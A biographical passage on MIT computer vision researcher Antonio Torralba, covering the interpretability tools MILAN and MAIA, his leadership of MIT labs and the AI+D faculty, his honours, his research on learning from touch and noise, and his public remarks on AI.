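These methods could only find concepts on a list. One GAN unit responded to the white bands above and below letterboxed pictures, but the program had no name for them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes its own description of each unit. Bau was the third of the six authors and Torralba the fifth.

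To train it, they showed people the 15 pictures that produced the strongest responses in each of about 20,000 units and asked what the highlighted areas had in common. MILAN learned from the answers how likely a person is to use a description d for a set of pictures E, written p(d | E), and how likely the description is for any unit at all, written p(d). It picks the description with the highest value of

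p(d | E) ÷ p(d)^0.2.

The division lowers the scores of phrases that would suit almost anything. Suppose "similar colours" has a probability of 0.02 for these pictures and 0.1 in general, while "splashes of water" has a probability of 0.015 for these pictures and 0.0001 in general. The first phrase scores about 0.03 and the second about 0.09, so MILAN chooses "splashes of water".

MILAN agreed with human descriptions more closely than Network Dissection did on all four networks in the comparison. It also helped researchers find problems in networks. Networks trained on photographs with blurred faces still formed units that responded to faces. MILAN found 142 of them, compared with 213 in networks trained on the original photographs. In another test, the researchers trained a network on pictures that often had the right answer written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random words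 there. Removing 13 units that MILAN had linked to text raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers didn't use the test pictures to decide when to stop removing units.

MILAN's mistakes were sometimes odd. It described a unit that responded to brass instruments as "noodle dishes", and its description of a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Removing units with mixed descriptions hurt accuracy less than removing random ones, so they seemed to matter less than average. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating descriptions of units, points out that MILAN depends on the human descriptions it learned from, which limits its use elsewhere. That set of examples was still limited, though much larger than the fixed list of concepts it replaced.

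Zhou had moved to the Chinese University of Hong Kong by 2018, and Bau to Northeastern University by 2022. Bau and Torralba still published together in 2023, according to a list of papers from MIT CSAIL, but neither Bau nor Zhou co-wrote MILAN's successor.

That successor was MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues presented in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), with Torralba as last author. MAIA was meant to do some interpretability research, the study of what the parts of a trained network represent and do, unaided. It used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes both text and images, to write and run small programs that could find the images a unit responded to most strongly, generate new ones and edit them. If a unit seemed to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA could test that guess with images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, whereas MILAN had no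 way to test its guesses.

To compare MAIA with MILAN, the researchers used each system's descriptions of 100 units in each of three networks to predict which new pictures would produce strong responses. MAIA's predictions were better than MILAN's in all three networks and often about as good as those of human experts using the same tools. But MAIA still needed human help, because it tended to favour its first guess and draw conclusions from a few pictures.

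Other researchers have built on MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts its tools, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses it to label concepts from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate a layer's responses into simpler components. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts these components as units, along with mixtures of units. This follows up on the rotation experiment, which left open the possibility that well-chosen mixtures may be easier to interpret than single filters.

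### Checking the automated researcher

Torralba was the fourth of eight authors on *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which questions how researchers judge such systems. The team built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, to explain attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a language model uses as it processes a text. They tested the agent on six tasks for which human researchers had already published explanations. In one, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

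The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but in 150 ordinary texts that word received the most attention only 42% of the time.

Claude could also give some of the answers from memory. When asked about the Mary and John task without any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles. To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results with the real ones. The agent's accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so it was not relying on memory alone. With less noise, its accuracy hardly fell, which could mean either that it remembered the answers or that it could still read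 the results. Memorization is probably less of a problem for MAIA's main test, which checked descriptions against the responses of randomly chosen units instead of published answers.

The paper proposes a test that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so heads that an agent groups together should be more interchangeable with each other than with the rest. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, the groups published by human researchers scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups scored −0.28. In some tasks, the agent's best runs beat the published groups. The test can show that two heads do the same job, but not whether the agent has described that job correctly.

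## What has he led at MIT, what has he been honoured for, and what does he say about AI?

From 2017, Torralba also ran organisations at MIT alongside this research. He led MIT's side of a joint laboratory with IBM, led a university-wide programme on intelligence, and has headed the AI+D faculty since 1 January 2020.

### The Watson lab and the Quest

In September 2017 Anantha Chandrakasan, MIT's dean of engineering, announced Torralba's appointment as MIT director of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (MIT News, *New leadership for MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*). The lab, founded that year, funded joint research by MIT professors and IBM scientists. By 2026 it had funded more than 210 projects, which led to over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles (MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*). Torralba was director for about three of those nine years, so much of that output came after his term. In April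 2026 MIT and IBM added quantum computing to the lab's research and renamed it the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, 2026).

Within a year, Torralba took on a second post as the first director of the MIT Quest for Intelligence. Martin Schmidt, MIT's provost and senior academic officer, announced the appointment to staff and students on 11 June 2018, effective immediately (Schmidt 2018, *Antonio Torralba appointed director of the MIT Quest for Intelligence*). The Quest was meant to discover the principles of intelligence and build useful tools from them, which required cooperation between departments that seldom worked together. MIT News reported that Schmidt praised Torralba's "remarkable talents as a convener of people".

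Aude Oliva, who had developed the gist descriptor with him, became the Quest's executive director and held the same title at the Watson lab. The neuroscientist James DiCarlo ran the Core, the part of the Quest responsible for the science and engineering of human and machine intelligence.

Torralba left both posts in 2020, according to Halpern. He probably left because he had just become head of AI+D. According to the MIT School of Science's announcement, *James DiCarlo named director of the MIT Quest for Intelligence*, DiCarlo succeeded him at the Quest, and Oliva was by then MIT director of the Watson lab.

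### Head of AI+D

When MIT founded the Schwarzman College of Computing, it made EECS, its largest department, part of both the new college and the School of Engineering, because the college needed computer science and the school needed electrical engineering. MIT EECS's *Departmental Organization*, the 2019 plan for the change, explains that MIT kept EECS as one department because there was no clear academic boundary along which to divide it and students benefited from a single programme. But the department had become too large to keep making decisions by discussion and broad agreement, so MIT created three overlapping faculties inside it, for electrical engineering, computer science and AI+D. A professor can belong to two of them.

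AI+D combined artificial intelligence and machine learning, which computer scientists had developed, with the study of information and decision systems, which electrical engineers had developed. The latter includes estimating a quantity from noisy measurements and controlling a machine. A self-driving car needs both fields, since it may use a neural network to find a pedestrian and then has to estimate where the pedestrian is heading and decide how hard to brake. Torralba trained in signal processing, a branch of electrical engineering.

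A faculty head runs searches for new professors and recommends whom to hire, but the head of EECS must approve each offer and the deans make the final decision. The faculty head also prepares promotion cases, reviews professors' performance and oversees teaching in the area, but controls only as much of the budget as the deans allow. He reports jointly to the deans of engineering and computing, and to the head of EECS on day-to-day matters. The post therefore gives its holder considerable influence over who teaches AI at MIT, though others can overrule him on most important decisions.

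Park and LoTurco (2019), in *Restructuring the MIT Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science*, announced the first three heads, whom the deans chose with help from a committee of 15 professors. Joel Voldman headed electrical engineering and Arvind, who used a single name, headed computer science. In December 2026, MIT School of Engineering's *Leadership* still listed Torralba as head of AI+D, but other people held the other two posts.

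The most visible result of AI+D's work is an undergraduate major. The 2019 plan had asked the new faculty to develop a minor and perhaps a major. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer science professor, presented the proposal for a major to a student advisory group in November 2021, according to *New Course 6 major proposed in AI+Decision Making* (2021) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. The major would cover machine learning, symbolic reasoning, computer vision, language, robotics and medical AI. Students have been able to choose it since autumn 2022, according to MIT EECS's *6-4*. Fox Business later called it MIT's second most popular undergraduate major, in a broadcast summarised by MIT News.

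AI+D also tried to reach people outside MIT. In April 2022 Aleksander Madry and Pablo Parrilo proposed a master's degree in the subject, partly because a major open only to MIT students would take longer to have an effect (The Tech, 2022).

Torralba's personal contribution to this work is hard to measure. Under the plan, the faculty head directs the committee for each major, so he was responsible for the AI+D major. But his colleagues presented both proposals and may well have done most of the design.

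### Honours and the textbook

Most of Torralba's awards are for research. In 2008, a year after he joined the faculty, the US National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, a grant for promising young professors. He shared the best student paper award at the 2009 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main meetings, and won the J. K. Aggarwal Prize of the International Association for Pattern Recognition in 2010. He received an Amazon Research Award in 2016 and MIT's Frank Quick Faculty Research Innovation Fellowship in 2017.

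Two professional societies have made him a fellow. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected him in 2021. It chooses fellows for significant contributions to the field, typically spanning a decade or more. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) included him in its 2025 class, which Halpern reported in February 2026. ACM fellows can qualify through accomplishments in computing, service to other computer scientists, or both. Fellow is ACM's highest grade of membership. Halpern calls it the society's highest honour, but that description fits the Turing Award better. The reasons both societies give apply to every fellow, so they are little guide to which of his work the judges valued.

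In 2020 Torralba received the Mark Everingham Prize, which is for service to other computer vision researchers. It commemorates the scientist who led the PASCAL benchmark, and creators of datasets are natural candidates. His work on LabelMe and Places would qualify. The award came at an awkward time, because he and his co-authors withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images that same year. In 2021 the same committee of computer vision researchers gave him the first Thomas Huang Memorial Prize. He had also done more routine service, as an associate editor of the *International Journal of Computer Vision* and as a program chair of CVPR in 2015.

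In 2017, MIT gave him the Louis D. Smullin Award for teaching. He later wrote *Foundations of Computer Vision*, a textbook of more than 800 pages, with Phillip Isola and William Freeman.

UPC gave Torralba an honorary doctorate in March 2022, after its telecommunications school and its Interdisciplinary Higher Education Centre jointly proposed him. In his oration, Ferran Marqués praised Torralba for basing computer vision on experiments with human perception, and for publishing his datasets while remaining critical of them. He also credited Torralba with taking UPC students into his group every year since 2011 for their final projects. Some had stayed for doctorates, and the link had led to joint projects such as Providence+, which monitors tropical forests.

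### Learning from sound, touch and noise

In his speech at that ceremony, Torralba said he had spent the previous five years combining vision with hearing and touch. He cited the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that the senses supply so much information about our surroundings that the brain does not need very complex calculations. AI researchers, by contrast, had concentrated on ever larger networks that needed ever more computing power. Research on touch was still at an early stage, he said, but touch might be essential for machines to learn for themselves and connect what they learn to the physical world.

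The argument depends on one sense providing the answers another can learn from. Torralba had explained this using sound in a September 2017 talk. Joho the Blog's *Antonio Torralba on machine vision, human vision* summarised the talk live, warning that the notes paraphrased him and might contain mistakes. Small children learn to see without anyone labelling what is in front of them. A network can do something similar by watching films and predicting the sound that goes with each picture. The soundtrack shows whether the prediction was right, so the films don't need labels. To predict the noise of traffic or surf, the network has to recognise cars or waves. When Torralba's team looked inside such a network, they found units that detected waves and faces, and even babies' faces, which go with a different sound.

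Touch data is harder to collect because films do not record touch. In *Connecting Touch and Vision via Cross-Modal Prediction*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2019) collected their own with a robot arm. Torralba was the last of the four authors. The arm carried a GelSight sensor, a soft pad about 1.5 centimetres across with a camera underneath that films how the pad deforms when pressed against something. A webcam filmed the scene at the same time. The arm made 12,000 touches on 195 household objects, and each touch gave 250 pairs of images, for a total of 3 million.

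The researchers then trained networks of the GAN type to predict what the sensor would record from the webcam video, and to predict the webcam picture from the sensor. Around 60% of the time the arm was in the air, touching nothing. A network trained on such recordings tends to produce a flat, featureless touch image whatever it sees. Li and colleagues therefore gave each moment t a weight w for how much texture the sensor had recorded, and picked training examples with probability

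p(t) = w(t) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

If three empty moments each have weight 1 and a touch on a woven cloth has weight 7, the program picks the cloth 70% of the time instead of 25%.

A patch of 1.5 centimetres also gives little information about a whole table of objects. So when a network had to predict the picture from touch, the researchers gave it a photograph of the same scene without the arm. It only had to work out where the arm was touching and draw it in. That is much easier than imagining an object from its feel, and it makes the result less striking than the phrase "learning to see by touching" suggests. The researchers judged the pictures by how realistic they looked to people and whether the touch was in the right place. These tests show that sight and touch can predict each other to some extent, but they do not measure whether a system that has learned from touch needs fewer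 labelled photographs. Torralba's larger claim was still a hope in 2022, when he said only that touch "may be" essential.

Other projects did not use the robot. *Dynamic Modeling of Hand-Object Interactions via Tactile Sensing* (2021) cites two that Torralba did with Wojciech Matusik: textiles that sense touch, and a carpet that lets a program infer a person's pose. The amount of data has since grown a lot. *TouchScale* (2026) provides 500 hours of human vision and touch data, recorded with gloves that have sensors on the palm and all five fingers. A model trained on it predicts where both hands press on an object and how hard.

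Torralba also tried a more radical way to reduce the need for photographs. Collections of real photographs are expensive to build and raise problems of bias and privacy, as he had learned from Tiny Images. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network could learn to see from images that a short program makes at random. Torralba was again the last author, and the Watson lab helped fund the work.

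One of the programs drops shapes of random sizes onto a canvas until they cover it. Another imitates a known regularity of photographs. A computer can describe any picture as a sum of striped patterns, from coarse to fine. In photographs, the strength A of a pattern falls as its frequency f rises, roughly as

A = 1 ÷ f^α, with α close to 1.

When α is 1, stripes that are twice as fine are half as strong. The program makes noise that follows a version of this rule, with the bias toward horizontal and vertical directions that Torralba and Oliva described in photographs in 2003. A third program uses an untrained GAN to produce blotches and streaks.

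The researchers trained the network, without labels, to produce similar descriptions for two random crops of the same noise image and different descriptions for crops of different images. They then kept the network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its descriptions of ImageNet photographs. The classifier had one guess per photograph among 1,000 categories.

| Images the network first learned from | Correct on ImageNet |
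|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 4.36% |
| Random shapes | 20.00% |
| Noise with the statistics of photographs | 35.28% |
| Untrained GAN | 38.12% |
| Four kinds of noise together | 40.06% |
| Places | 55.59% |
| ImageNet | 67.50% |

Training on noise closed about 57% of the gap between an untrained network and one trained on ImageNet. This is a lot for images that contain no objects, but real photographs worked much better. The experiment also still needed labelled photographs, because the final classifier learned its categories from them.

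Variety mattered more than realism. Baradad and colleagues measured how much of ImageNet's range each artificial collection covered, and how many of its images resembled ImageNet's. Across the collections, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with coverage and −0.67 with resemblance, though resemblance helped slightly when coverage was equal. Computer-generated scenes of blocks or mazes looked fairly realistic but were too much alike. The mixture in the table had four times as many images as each single collection, which could partly explain its lead. But an endless supply of new images from the untrained GAN raised the GAN's score only to 38.94%, so mixing different kinds of noise probably helped too.

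Baradad and colleagues suggested that vision might be a simpler problem than researchers had thought. They also warned that a system trained on noise could still work better on some kinds of picture than others. Torralba and Baradad published a sequel in 2022. In June 2023 Torralba presented the approach at CSAIL's 60th anniversary, in a talk that the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines lists as *Using Visual Noise, Not Human-Generated Labels, To Train AI*. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), which describes training a newer type of network with procedurally generated data, cites both the original paper and the sequel.

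### Public statements about AI

Torralba has talked most often about how little people understand the networks they build. In the 2017 talk he gave the example of a network that can tell that a bedroom is in a hotel, though nobody knows how, and he presented Network Dissection as a way to find out. In 2022 he said at UPC that the equations behind neural networks are fairly simple, but the representation a network builds with them is hidden. He treats this opacity as a problem that experiments can reduce, much as neuroscientists use experiments to study the brain.

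He has been firmer about who should make decisions, saying in Pompeu Fabra University's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a magazine article from about 2021, that "decisions that affect human beings cannot be made by machines". In his view, a machine can offer a diagnosis, but a person must assess what to do, because machines bear no responsibility. But a doctor who can't tell why a program flags a possible tumour is in a poor position to assess its advice, so in practice the rule depends on progress in explaining opaque networks.

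In the same article he called machines a mirror that reflects our own defects, and saw this as an opportunity because people can use them to discover biases they had not noticed. His work with Efros had revealed such biases in image collections. He said AI+D's students also practised finding them, by looking for gender bias in a program that had learned language from biased texts.

Torralba gave his fullest recent interview, *I have cameras too, and that doesn't make me a good photographer*, to the Catalan newspaper Ara, which published it on 17 March 2025. He said that people should not be afraid of systems such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which he sees as tools, and that fear keeps people from learning to use them. He did not accept that ChatGPT would suddenly be able to write newspaper articles by itself. He said an artist gets a much better picture from an image generator than he does, because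 the artist knows what to ask for and how to judge and correct the result. He compared this to owning a camera, which had not made him a good photographer.

The comparison is a reasonable argument that skill will still matter, but it is less reassuring about jobs. Good photographers remained better than amateurs after everyone had a camera, though that does not show how many of them could still make a living. An editor might also accept a worse article if it cost almost nothing. Torralba did not discuss either point in the interview.

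Asked whether Europe regulates AI too much, Torralba said that each society decides according to its values. But he added that a society that regulates heavily and still wants to make progress must also fund the techniques needed to meet the rules, because regulation without that funding is a hindrance. He saw a clear gap between Europe and the United States, but thought some companies in France and England were doing very interesting work.

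Ara also describes him as a member of Spain's international advisory board on AI. La Moncloa's *Spain sets up the International Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024) does not include him among the council's 11 members, and he is also missing from the list that Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) published two months after the interview. The newspaper may have meant a different body or made a mistake. Torralba has no known public position on catastrophic risks from AI.

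He told Ara that he was more interested in understanding intelligence than in particular applications, and that the word "artificial" was secondary for him. Machines and animals obey the same physical laws, so he expects similar principles to govern both. He saw some convergence between the solutions that work in AI and those found in biology, though it was still far from complete. He said that even a system like ChatGPT can be studied as if it were a natural object.

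When the newspaper asked where AI would be in five or ten years, he predicted that robotics would change the most. He said that recent advances had all been in software, that the robots people once expected had not arrived, and that the most sophisticated robot we have is a vacuum cleaner that sometimes gets stuck under chairs. He was presumably thinking of home robots, since his own touch experiments had used an industrial arm.
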